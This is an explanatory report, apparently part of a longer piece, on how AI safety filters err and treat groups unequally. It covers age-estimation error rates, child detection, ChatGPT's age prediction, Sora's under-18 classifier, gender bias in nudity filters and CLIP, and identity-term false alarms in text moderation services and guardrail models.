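Testers can check an age estimate against a date of birth. The usual measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between estimated and actual age. If a system estimates one 17-year-old at 15 and another at 19, its mean absolute error is two years. The measure doesn't distinguish estimates that are too high from those that are too low. Under a filter's under-18 rule, estimating a 17-year-old at 19 lets a minor pass as an adult, while an estimate that is too low could get an innocent picture blocked only if the person is an adult.

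*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports NIST's test of six age-estimation algorithms on about 11 million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. On the visa photographs, which NIST had also used in 2014, the lowest mean absolute error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in 2024. Errors were almost always larger for female faces than for male faces.

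No algorithm was best at everything. For people aged 18 to 24, Incode's algorithm had an average error of 3.0 years on photographs from immigration offices, compared with 3.7 for Neurotechnology's. On border photographs, which officers take quickly with a webcam, Neurotechnology's did better, with an average error of 3.4 years compared with 4.5 for Incode's. A company that chose an age classifier by its results on carefully taken portraits might therefore pick the worse one for its users' casual photographs.

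By April 2025, NIST had tested 22 algorithms that estimate age. Hanaoka's presentation gives average errors for people aged 14 to 30 in good photographs, ranging from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. When an algorithm from the company Idemia also had an earlier picture of the same person at a known age, its average error fell from 3.02 to 1.99 years. Part of the error evidently comes from people who consistently look older or younger than they are, but a filter given only one photograph of a stranger has no earlier picture to compare it with.

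The gaps between groups have narrowed since then. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in the February 2026 results, an algorithm from the company ROC had the lowest error so far for people born in West Africa, at 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May, average errors and demographic gaps were still falling among the newest algorithms. The errors suppliers report for their own systems can be even lower. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, notes that the company Yoti reports an average error of 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17. POST also cites government guidance that puts the best systems' error at about 2.5 years around the boundary between 16 and 18, where a filter most needs to be accurate.

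A small average error in estimating age can still put many people on the wrong side of an age limit. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed NIST's results for an algorithm that the German company Cognitec submitted in April 2026. The British government had chosen Cognitec to supply age estimates for asylum cases. The algorithm judged more than two thirds of 16-year-olds to be adults in border photographs, and more than a third in the better-quality photographs from immigration offices. Across all the photographs, it judged more than half of the 16-year-olds born in West Africa to be adults, but less than a quarter of those born in Eastern Europe. The results by sex were less consistent. Boys were more likely than girls to be judged adults in the border photographs, but less likely in the others.

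Lighthouse also obtained an internal report from the British Home Office, which had tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. Even the best supplier's algorithm judged the average 17-year-old to be over 18. For girls from Sub-Saharan Africa, its average error was 4.6 years. The Home Office says the technology will assist its officers and not overrule them. Cognitec told Biometric Update that every algorithm in NIST's test shows such differences, that its own differences are small for its level of accuracy, and that they often result from poor image quality. The large gap between results for border and office photographs shows that image quality matters, but filters still face the problem because users upload poor photographs too.

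A common safeguard is to require an estimate well above the legal age. A website for adults might let people in without further checks only if they appear to be at least 25. This sharply reduces the number of children who pass as adults, but it stops more young adults. It can also make the remaining errors more uneven between groups. At a cut-off of 18, Cognitec's algorithm was more than twice as likely to pass a West African 16-year-old as an Eastern European one. At 24, it was more than 10 times as likely.

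Fewer West African children passed as adults at the higher cut-off, even though the rise in the ratio makes it sound as if the safeguard made things worse for them. As an invented example, suppose the share who passed fell from 50% to 5% in one group and from 24% to 0.4% in the other. The ratio would rise from about 2 to more than 12, while the gap would shrink from 26 percentage points to less than 5. A company that reported only the ratio would make its filter look worse even though it was protecting more children in both groups.

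An average error of three years doesn't show whether software guesses too old or too young, and the two mistakes harm different people. OpenAI's warning about Sora concerned people whose ages the software underestimates. The British tests found that software overestimated the ages of African teenagers, and a filter with that fault would treat some pictures of children as pictures of adults.

### Finding children in ordinary pictures

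Border and passport photographs show one person facing the camera, but filters also receive group photographs, drawings and pictures of people seen from behind. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) built a test from such material in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*. They took captioned pictures from the web, used software to pick out those that showed people, and randomly selected 10,000 of them. Two of the researchers judged whether each picture contained someone who was more likely than not under 18.

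The labellers went by apparent age and did not try to find out who the people were, partly because the law on abuse images often refers to how old someone appears. They also counted statues and cartoon characters. They labelled 1,675 pictures as showing a child and 8,262 as not, and left out 63 on which they could not agree. Their agreement was almost perfect, at about 0.98. People may therefore find it easier to say whether a picture shows a child than to put an exact age to a face.

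The software did much worse. The researchers tested Amazon's Rekognition, which estimates an age range for each face, and the language model DeepSeek-V3, which read only the captions. They also combined the two, counting a picture as showing a child if either one detected a child.

| Detector | Pictures with children that it found | Pictures without children that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, from the caption | 45.9% | 3.3% |
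| Rekognition, if the middle of any age range is below 18 | 61.0% | 2.5% |
| Rekognition, if the lower end of any age range is below 18 | 64.1% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Rekognition's lower end combined | 75.3% | 8.2% |

The best detector missed about one picture in four. Rekognition, which estimates age from the face, often failed because the child's face was hidden or only partly visible. DeepSeek failed when the caption didn't mention a child, and sometimes when it did. For example, it missed a picture with a caption about high school students standing by a locker.

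Combining the detectors worked because they missed different pictures, but they also wrongly flagged almost entirely different pictures. Separately, they flagged 3.3% and 5.1% of the pictures without children. Together they flagged 8.2%, nearly the sum of the two.

These results describe two ready-made products on a deliberately difficult test, and newer systems may do better. The researchers did not try a vision-language model that analyzes the whole picture, which could use a school uniform or a child's height when the face is out of view.

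### The age of ChatGPT's users

OpenAI has not published an error rate for the system that estimates the age of ChatGPT's users. Its help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, says only that the system "is not perfect". The only public figure comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported that the system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* (March 2026). At that rate, the system would mistake about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 for adults.

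The figure is secondhand, may be out of date, and covers only one of the two possible mistakes. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teenage version, but the complaints aren't enough to tell how common this is. For every 100 million adult users, each percentage point of error would affect a million people. In August 2026, Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* still listed detecting teenagers who give a false age among the open questions.

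The system guesses a user's age repeatedly, and OpenAI says that its predictions can change over time, so ChatGPT can move an adult into the teenage version after months of treating them as an adult. The share of adults misclassified at least once in a year could therefore be well above the share misclassified on a given day, and a single error rate would not measure both. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has verified it.

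### Sora's under-18 test

OpenAI published detailed results for Sora's under-18 classifier, which was supposed to flag only realistic depictions of children. The December 2024 test used 4,974 images.

| Pictures | Total | Flagged as a child | Passed | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 34 | 97.9% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 1,334 | 2.6% |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 | 727 | 30.8% |
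| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 | 958 | 0.7% |

OpenAI appears to have swapped two of its accuracy percentages, so the counts printed beside them are more reliable. It gives an accuracy of 99.28% for realistic adults and 97.37% for fictitious ones, but its counts show 1,334 of 1,370 realistic adults classified correctly (97.37%) and 958 of 965 fictitious ones (99.27%). Based on the counts, the classifier wrongly flagged 2.6% of realistic adults, not the 0.7% implied by the printed percentage.

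OpenAI reports a precision of 81%, meaning that 1,555 of the 1,921 flagged images showed realistic children. Most of the 366 mistakes were drawings of children. If the test had included only realistic people, precision would have been almost 98%.

Neither figure measures how often a flag would be right in practice, because more than half of the realistic people in the test were children. If Sora received 10,000 realistic photographs of people and 2% showed children, there would be 200 children and 9,800 adults. The classifier would flag 97.9% of the children, or about 196, and 2.6% of the adults, or about 258. More than half of the 454 flags would be wrong.

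OpenAI hasn't said what share of uploads showed children, so the 2% is an assumption. The next table shows the calculation for other shares.

| Share of 10,000 uploads that show children | Children flagged | Adults flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 196 | 258 | 43% |
| 10% | 979 | 236 | 81% |
| 20% | 1,957 | 210 | 90% |

Wrong flags outnumber right ones whenever children appear in fewer than about 2.6% of the photographs. If children appeared in 2%, the best detector in the test by Kireev and colleagues would find 151 of the 200 children and wrongly flag about 804 other pictures, so only 16% of its flags would be right. That test used harder pictures and counted cartoon children as children, so the comparison doesn't prove that OpenAI's classifier was better.

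A company might reasonably accept these numbers. In the 2% example, Sora would refuse to animate 258 photographs of adults and miss only four photographs of children. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed photograph could do and whether the adults can appeal.

The trade-off changes if the mistakes fall mostly on one group. Suppose a fifth of the 9,800 adults belong to a group whose ages the classifier tends to underestimate, and its error rate for them is double that for everyone else.

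| Adults | Number | Error rate | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected group | 1,960 | 5.3% | 103 |
| Everyone else | 7,840 | 2.6% | 206 |
| Total | 9,800 | 3.2% | 309 |

The affected group makes up 20% of the adults but receives a third of the wrongful blocks. The overall error rate rises only from 2.6% to 3.2%, which a company could easily attribute to a slightly different mix of pictures.

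The same could happen with children. If the group also made up a fifth of all children, and the classifier missed them twice as often as other children, it would miss about 171 of them in every million uploads instead of 86.

OpenAI's test was probably too small to reveal such a difference for a minority. The classifier wrongly flagged 36 of the 1,370 realistic adults. If a group made up 5% of those adults, it would have about 69 members in the test. The classifier would wrongly flag about two of them at the normal error rate and about four at double the rate. A difference of two pictures could easily be chance, so OpenAI would need thousands of pictures of adults from that group to measure its error rate with any confidence.

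## Image filters that block pictures of women more often

Several nudity filters flag harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men, although they have no label for gender. In a 2024 audit, one filter flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of the pictures of men in a set of web photographs. Women's photographs on the web may show more skin, which could explain part of the gap. The gap varies greatly between filters. The one built into Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flagged pictures of women and men at almost the same rate on a second set of photographs.

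### How a filter learns signs of gender

Early nudity filters counted skin-coloured pixels. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, note that this method could misjudge people in bikinis, especially those with larger bodies. Most later filters learn from a developer's collection of pornographic and harmless pictures, using whatever features separate the two. If women appear more often in the pornographic pictures, signs that a person is a woman become useful evidence that a picture is pornographic.

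Suppose women make up 80% of the people in the pornographic training pictures and 40% of those in the harmless ones (these numbers are invented). Women are then twice as common in the pornographic set as in the harmless set, while men are a third as common. If everything else in a close-up of bare shoulders suggests a 20% chance that it is pornographic, recognising a woman raises the estimate to 33%, and recognising a man lowers it to 8%. A filter with a threshold of 30% would block the picture of the woman and allow the one of the man. The same cue would hardly matter for a woman in a winter coat, so the problem mostly arises with ambiguous pictures.

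The people who label the training pictures can add a bias of their own. In The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suggested that straight men had probably labelled many of these pictures, and that they might see a man working out as fitness but a woman working out as sexual. This was an informed guess, since the companies had not said who their labellers were. But labelling certainly involves judgement. In *UnsafeBench* (2024), Qu, Shen and colleagues used written definitions to sort almost 13,000 images into safe, unsafe and unusable ones, and their agreement was only 0.47, where 1 is perfect.

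Some filters need no pornographic training pictures at all. They use CLIP, the vision-language model that can also guess gender from a face. CLIP converts a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers called an embedding. It learned from captioned web pictures to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Stable Diffusion's checker compares each finished picture with a fixed list of concepts, which according to Qu and colleagues includes "nude", "sex" and "porn". It blocks the picture if

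similarity(picture, concept) > threshold

for any concept on the list. If web captions often put sexual words next to pictures of women, an ordinary picture of a woman will start out closer to those concepts.

Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, looked for this association in nine CLIP models. They took 20 pictures each of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives from Google Images and left out any that were sexually suggestive. For each picture, they calculated how much closer it was to phrases such as "person to kiss" and "person to undress" than to job titles such as "surgeon". They then compared the women with the men:

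effect size = (average for women − average for men) ÷ standard deviation across all the pictures

Pictures of female chief executives were significantly closer to the sexual phrases in eight of the nine models, pictures of female doctors in seven, and pictures of female scientists in three. One of the models, ViT-L/14, has the same design as the image encoder in two of the filters that the 2024 audit tested. Its effect was 1.11 for doctors, 0.68 for chief executives and about zero for scientists; by convention, 0.8 is a large effect. The experiment measured associations, not blocking. A picture can be associated with "person to undress" and still fall far below a filter's threshold.

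### The 2024 audit of three filters

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested whether such filters really do flag women more often. (NSFW stands for "not safe for work".) They chose three filters that researchers and developers were already using:

- A neural network that scores each picture for five categories, including "porn" and "neutral". The audit counted a porn score above 0.7 as a flag.
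- A classifier from LAION, the organisation behind several very large collections of web images. It adds a small trained network to CLIP, and again a score above 0.7 counted as a flag.
- Stable Diffusion's checker, which replaces a blocked picture with a black one.

Leu and colleagues ran all three on two collections of photographs, all of which they treated as harmless. Conceptual Captions comes from an automated crawl of the web, and COCO is a standard collection for training software to recognise objects. Human annotators had already recorded the perceived gender of the people in part of each collection. The researchers kept only pictures in which everyone appeared to be the same gender, which left 4,037 pictures of women and 7,069 of men from Conceptual Captions, and 3,611 of women and 8,017 of men from COCO. As a control, they added 11,685 pictures without people.

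| Filter | Conceptual Captions, women | Conceptual Captions, men | COCO, women | COCO, men | No people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-category network | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| LAION's classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

LAION's classifier flagged pictures of women about 28 times as often as pictures of men on Conceptual Captions and more than six times as often on COCO. It flagged only one picture without people, and its mistakes were mostly pictures of women. For Stable Diffusion's checker, the gap on Conceptual Captions was 1.4 percentage points, which is too large to be due to chance with this many pictures. On COCO, the checker flagged women and men at practically the same rate, with 45 pictures of women and 99 from a larger number of pictures of men.

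A misprint in the paper affects one of its conclusions. The paper gives the five-category network's error rate on the control pictures as 0.397%, but 10 flags among 11,685 pictures is 0.09%. Based on the printed figure, Leu and colleagues describe the network's results on COCO as similar to the control. But the network flagged 49 of the 11,628 COCO pictures, or 0.42%, about five times the control rate. The paper also reports a total of 834 flags for LAION's classifier on Conceptual Captions, while the rates it gives by gender imply about 795. Even if all the missing flags were on pictures of men, the men's rate would be only 1.2%.

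Leu and colleagues found that most of the women in the flagged pictures were playing sports, eating or posing for the camera. Few of the flagged pictures showed men, and many of those men had features that people associate with femininity. The researchers also made heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that contribute most to the filter's score. One method hides random patches of a picture and records how the score changes. The maps for LAION's classifier centred on faces, especially women's faces. In one picture, the hot spot was a woman's face even though the man beside her was showing much more skin.

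The other two filters also reacted to women's faces, though Stable Diffusion's checker did so less strongly. It also mistakenly flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts. Each heat map explains a single picture, and the paper does not count how many flagged pictures followed each pattern, so the maps are better at suggesting a cause than at showing how much of the gap it explains.

All three filters flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. On Conceptual Captions, LAION's classifier flagged 8.4% of pictures of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of pictures of darker-skinned people, while Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 5.2% and 1.6%. The samples had about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people, and the five-category network's rate for darker skin on Conceptual Captions is based on a single flagged picture. The audit didn't break down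 the results by gender and skin tone together, so a different mix of women and men in the two groups could account for some of the difference. A filter that raises fewer false alarms for people with darker skin may also miss more real nudity in pictures of them.

Leu and colleagues didn't measure how often the filters missed nudity for any group, because they had no reliably labelled set of explicit pictures and had ethical objections to downloading one. Their results therefore show who is affected by false alarms, but not how well the filters catch explicit pictures.

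The paper's text and table disagree on the results by age. According to the text, LAION's classifier was one of the two filters that were worst on children, and Stable Diffusion's checker was worst on people aged 15 to 29. The table shows the reverse, with the checker flagging 9.1% of pictures of children under 15 and 4.0% of pictures of adults aged 30 to 64, and LAION's classifier flagging 12.3% of the 15-to-29 group and only 1.2% of the children. Many of the flagged children were babies who were undressed or wearing only a nappy.

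### Commercial "raciness" scores

The three filters in the audit are free to download. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sold similar tools to other companies, and two journalists tested these tools for the Guardian on hundreds of photographs. Besides detecting nudity, some of the tools scored "raciness", or how sexually suggestive a picture is. Microsoft's tool scored a photograph of two women in underwear 96% for raciness and a photograph of two men in underwear 14%.

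Medical pictures also scored high. The US National Cancer Institute published a photograph that shows how to examine a breast for lumps. Google's tool gave it the top raciness score, Amazon's labelled it explicit nudity, and Microsoft's rated it sexually explicit with 82% confidence.

In the most informative experiment, one of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, was the model. Microsoft's tool scored him below 22% for raciness when he was bare-chested in long trousers. When he put on a bra, which covered more of him, the score rose to 97%. With the bra next to him instead, it was 99%. The tool must have been reacting to the bra, because his body was the same in every photo and he showed no more skin than in the first. A filter that has learned to treat bras as a sign of sexual content will mostly affect women, even if it doesn't detect gender.

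The journalists also posted the two underwear photographs on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Within an hour, the picture of women had 8 views and the picture of men had 655. One pair of posts can't show that a raciness score caused the difference, and LinkedIn did not confirm that it used one. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that her team's initial results did not suggest a disproportionate rate of false alarms for women. Some of the tests date from 2021, and the Guardian did not publish error rates for a defined sample, so the tests are best read as examples of what the versions tested could do.

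### Filters that select training data

A nudity filter can also remove pictures of women from an image generator's training data. No user sees a block, but the generator may then draw fewer women. Filtering the audit's Conceptual Captions pictures with LAION's classifier would raise the ratio of pictures of men to pictures of women from 1.75 to about 2.1.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes the filters used to remove sexual and violent pictures from the model's training data. OpenAI set them to catch as many of these pictures as possible, even if that meant many false alarms. They removed about 5% of the data, most of it harmless. Captions containing the word "woman" became 14% less frequent, compared with 6% for "man". If the two words had started out equally common, about 48 captions with "woman" would remain for every 52 with "man". OpenAI also trained two test models,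 one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first drew mostly men and the second drew almost only men.

OpenAI suspected that the original pictures showed women in more sexualised settings and that the classifiers were themselves biased. Its remedy did not require knowing how much each cause contributed. A second model estimated how likely each remaining picture was to come from the unfiltered data. A picture with an estimate of 80% was typical of what the filter had removed, so it counted four times in training (80 ÷ 20). With these weights, the changes for "woman" and "man" both shrank to about 1%. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI also made the filters less strict, which enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against drawing women.

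Filters unrelated to nudity can have a similar effect. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examines a quality filter that keeps a web picture only if CLIP scores it as matching its caption. In a sample of about 11,000 pictures with a single face, those that Amazon's software labelled male passed 3.8 percentage points more often than those it labelled female. There were 42.1% more male than female faces before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards.

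Among people who looked younger than 20, however, girls and women passed more often than boys and men. The gender labels were only software guesses, and Hong and colleagues warn that the filter may have been reacting to something other than gender, such as better captions on the websites where men's pictures tend to appear.

### The filters in current image generators

No published audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how often the filters in current image generators block harmless pictures of women and men. The nearest studies make other comparisons. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) applies OpenAI's and Amazon's image moderation to the output of several generators and reports the results by type of harm. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) compares refusals by race, and found that Meta's generator was less likely to refuse to make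 "seductive" pictures of Black girls than of white or Asian girls.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of whom Google's and OpenAI's image generators draw by default, cites earlier research by Balestri on ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Balestri found stricter moderation of content specific to women than of content specific to men. This is the most direct hint that the problem persists in newer systems, but a generator's own refusals could produce the same pattern without any image filter.

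User complaints differ over whom the filters treat more strictly. The post *DALL·E API* on OpenAI's developer forum claims that the filter is stricter with female subjects in art. Another post, *Gender-Based Filtering in Image Generation*, says that ChatGPT blocked images of affection between two men but allowed them for other couples. Neither post is enough to show how often this happens.

The results for Stable Diffusion's old checker are a poor guide to newer filters, because their accuracy is so different. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. The checker matched their labels on 59.0% of the images, and OpenAI's moderation model matched them on 89.2%. The checker's focus on sexual concepts may explain some of its misses, but it was still a weak filter overall. It had the smallest gender gap in the 2024 audit, and a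 more accurate filter could have a smaller or larger gap.

### Whether women's pictures are more revealing

A filter that reacted only to bare skin would still flag pictures of women more often if those pictures showed more skin. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it flags 30% of revealing pictures and 1% of all others, regardless of gender. If 20% of the pictures of women and 2% of the pictures of men are revealing, it will flag 6.8% of the pictures of women and 1.6% of the pictures of men.

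The pictures of women and men probably do differ. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, found that two versions of Stable Diffusion, trained on pictures like those on the web, showed women with bare shoulders and low necklines more often than men, even when the prompt asked only for a front photo. In *Investigating toxicity and Bias in stable diffusion text-to-image models*, prompts about women accounted for 69.2% of the sexual images and prompts about men for 30.8%. Biased detection software could inflate such counts, as Doh and colleagues acknowledge about the detector they used. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, avoided this problem by asking people to judge 1,200 generated images. The raters judged pictures of non-binary people, whom the filter audits leave out, to be the most sexualised.

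The objection also fits part of the 2024 audit. Leu and colleagues suggest that Conceptual Captions, which was collected more loosely, may contain more borderline pictures, and the gap for LAION's classifier was much wider there than on COCO. But bare skin is unlikely to explain all of it. If the classifier flagged every revealing picture and nothing else, almost a fifth of the women's pictures would be revealing, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the men's. That doesn't match the athletes and diners the researchers found among the flagged women.

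Riccio and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by testing three other filters on 3,173 artworks from an online collection, all tagged as male or female nudes. They counted every flag as a mistake because they believed platforms should allow artistic nudity.

| Filter | Female nudes flagged | Male nudes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 35.0% | 35.7% |
| Private Detector | 7.7% | 4.5% |

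When the pictures of men and women both showed nudity, the gap disappeared for OpenNSFW2. For the other two filters it was statistically significant but far smaller than the gap for LAION's classifier. Private Detector's rates are low partly because it is lenient, and it also missed more than a quarter of the pornographic pictures in a separate test. The remaining gap could still have an explanation other than bias, because paintings differ from photographs and nudes can differ in pose and in how much they show.

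The objection is weakest against Mauro's bra test, because the score rose as the amount of bare skin fell. The association that Wolfe and colleagues found also holds up, since they had removed suggestive pictures, but they found it in CLIP, not in a working filter. The 18.5% figure for LAION's classifier still measures how many harmless pictures of women it would block, but not how strongly it reacts to gender. The small gap for Stable Diffusion's checker on Conceptual Captions could easily come from differences between the pictures alone.

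The cause makes little difference to a woman whose holiday photograph is blocked. If the policy allows swimwear, the block is a mistake whether the filter reacted to her face or to her shoulders. The developer needs to know the cause to fix the filter. If it reacts to bare skin, the developer would have to train it to allow more, and if it reacts to faces and bras, to ignore them.

A test could separate the two by comparing women and men who show the same amount of skin. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), a study of generated images, offers a suitable measure. Software divides the visible person into regions, and the score is

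skin exposure = body skin ÷ (body skin + face + clothing + hair)

where each term is an area in the picture. Faces don't count as exposed skin, so a portrait doesn't score high merely because it is a close-up. A tester would sort harmless photographs into bands by this score and compare the false positive rates for women and men within each band. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 3%, each band would need about 1,500 pictures of women and 1,500 of men. Bare chests would have to stay out, because many nudity rules explicitly treat them differently by gender.

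Photographs matched by skin can still differ in other ways, such as pose and type of clothing. A second test could avoid this by changing only the face and hair in a photograph. Developers would need similar edits to remove gender cues before filtering. If the score rises when a woman's face and hair replace a man's, the filter is reacting to signs of gender. Repeating the test with explicit pictures of consenting adults would show whether the filter also misses more nudity when the face is a man's.

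## Text filters that block mentions and dialects of some groups more often

A text filter can give a harmless sentence a higher hate score because the sentence mentions gay, Muslim or Jewish people. Research from 2019 showed that filters also flagged African American English too often, but there seems to be no comparable public test of a current guardrail model. Some chatbots refuse more requests when users state their race, gender or politics. That effect differs greatly between models and has almost disappeared in some newer ones.

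Three invented messages show how these effects arise:

- "My neighbour is gay and teaches chemistry." The filter may react to the group that the message mentions, if it has learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of hate.
- "She be working late, so I'ma call her tomorrow." The filter may react to the writer's dialect. If the people who labelled the training data took such grammar for rudeness, the filter learned to do the same.
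- "I'm a 15-year-old girl from Texas. How do people cheat on tests?" A chatbot reads the introduction together with the question, so it may refuse her and answer someone else.

A single message can combine mentions of race and gender with dialect, for example when a Black woman describes herself in African American English. A tester has to change one of these at a time to find out what triggers the filter.

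### Mentions in web text

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Four were filters that developers use to clean training data: a list of slurs, a list of sexual words and two classifiers. The other three were guardrail models: Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, from academic research. The table shows how often the two word lists and the guardrails flagged sentences that mentioned each group.

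| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

All three guardrails flagged transgender people more often than cisgender people, and women more often than men. The slur list flagged transgender people less often because it contains few slurs aimed at them.

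The rates are high because every sentence in this comparison had already set off at least one of the four training filters. Among 257,210 sentences that none of those filters had flagged, each guardrail flagged between 1.5% and 4.2%.

This selection also affects the gaps between groups. The sentences about transgender people contained words from the sexual list much more often, and the guardrails were more likely to flag sentences with those words. For example, a guardrail that didn't react to gender but flagged 70% of sentences with such a word and 20% of the others (invented rates) would flag 44% of the mentions of cisgender people and 58% of the mentions of transgender people. Qwen3Guard's actual gap was wider, so sexual vocabulary may explain part of it. The paper doesn't compare transgender and cisgender mentions with similar vocabulary, which would show how much of the gap remains.

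The word list can't explain every gap. It matched similar shares of the mentions of Western Europeans (46.4%) and South Asians (43.4%), yet Llama Guard flagged 6.5% of the Western European mentions and 25.8% of the South Asian ones. The sentences may still have differed in topic.

Mentions of Central Americans had the most extreme flag rates, at 95.9% for Llama Guard and 98.7% for Qwen3Guard. The paper gives no sample size for this group, but the slur list flagged 0.2% of its sentences, which is only possible with at least 400 sentences, so the high rates are not due to a tiny sample. But the sexual list matched 99.3% of the sentences, so many of them may have come from similar pages, such as advertisements for sex sites. If so, the rates are weak evidence of how a guardrail treats a news report from Guatemala.

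In the paper's table, only Qwen3Guard flagged mentions of non-binary people clearly more often than mentions of men, though the text describes all three guardrails as more sensitive to non-binary people. Qwen3Guard flagged 52.9% of non-binary mentions. Llama Guard flagged 18.9%, about the same as for men, and MD-Judge flagged 23.8%, a lower rate than for men.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that guardrails had flagged. One of these sentences praised two fictional characters, including an African-American drag queen.

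The guardrails' precision is below 9% when measured against the students' decisions, but this is far too harsh a measure. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students' agreement with one another was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect. The students also weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, while a guardrail classifies messages as safe or unsafe. For example, the students wanted to keep some political attacks on immigration because removing them would erase a viewpoint.

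### Whether the mentions occur in more abusive text

Developers can answer that abusive people write about some groups more than others, so a good filter should flag more mentions of those groups. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the sentences about one group are abusive, compared with 5% of the sentences about another. A filter that catches 80% of abusive sentences and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones will flag 20% of the sentences about the first group and about 9% of those about the second. It flags the first group more than twice as often, even though its error rates are the same for both. The comparison by Stranisci and colleagues can't rule out this explanation, because most of the sentences had no labels marking them as abusive or harmless.

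One way to test this reply is to count false alarms among harmless sentences only. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues did this in *Lost in Moderation* (2025), sending more than five million queries between March and August 2024 to five moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that makes Perspective. The services often flagged harmless text about Black and LGBTQ people. In the worst case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so the service wrongly flagged at least 185 sentences.

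False alarm rates still have a weakness. The harmless sentences about one group may be harder to judge, perhaps because more of them quote an insult in order to answer it. Hartmann and colleagues therefore also ran a swap test, which keeps the sentence and changes only the group. "My neighbour is gay" becomes "My neighbour is straight", and the tester compares the two scores:

effect of the word = score with the minority group − score with the majority group

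The rest of the sentence stays the same, so the amount of abuse a group receives online can't directly cause the difference. The researchers built about 25,700 sentence pairs from simple templates and another 9,200 from HateXplain, a collection of real posts that other researchers had labelled for hate speech.

Words for LGBTQ people raised the score in every service. "Gay" and its synonyms raised it by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". At that average, a sentence that scores 0.30 with "straight" would score 0.54 with "gay", and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. Amazon's service reacted most strongly to words for Muslims and Jews, though only in harmless sentences. Words for women and Black people had comparatively small effects, and words for Latino people often lowered the score. OpenAI's service showed the smallest differences overall.

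Google's service had a very high false alarm rate for text about Muslims, but the swap test showed that words such as "Muslim" didn't raise its scores much. The researchers suspect that it reacted to other words in those sentences, such as "Islam". Deleting the group's name before filtering wouldn't have fixed the false alarms.

The developers' premise is true of some training data. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained neutral words for these minorities were labelled as hate. The dataset was built to study hate speech, so the share in ordinary posts must be far lower. Some mentions of a group should score high because they are abusive, but a filter trained on that abuse can also learn to flag harmless mentions, such as the sentence about the neighbour who teaches chemistry. This can happen without anyone choosing it, whereas Facebook decided to give priority to slurs against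 certain groups.

To see what else went wrong, two of the researchers read 928 sentences that the services had flagged but the test collections had labelled harmless. Neutral sentences in which only the group's name seemed to raise the score accounted for 6% of the reasons they recorded for Perspective and 27% for Microsoft. Replies that argued against hate accounted for 6% to 9%, depending on the service. In 2% to 13% of cases, the researchers thought the service was right and the label was wrong.

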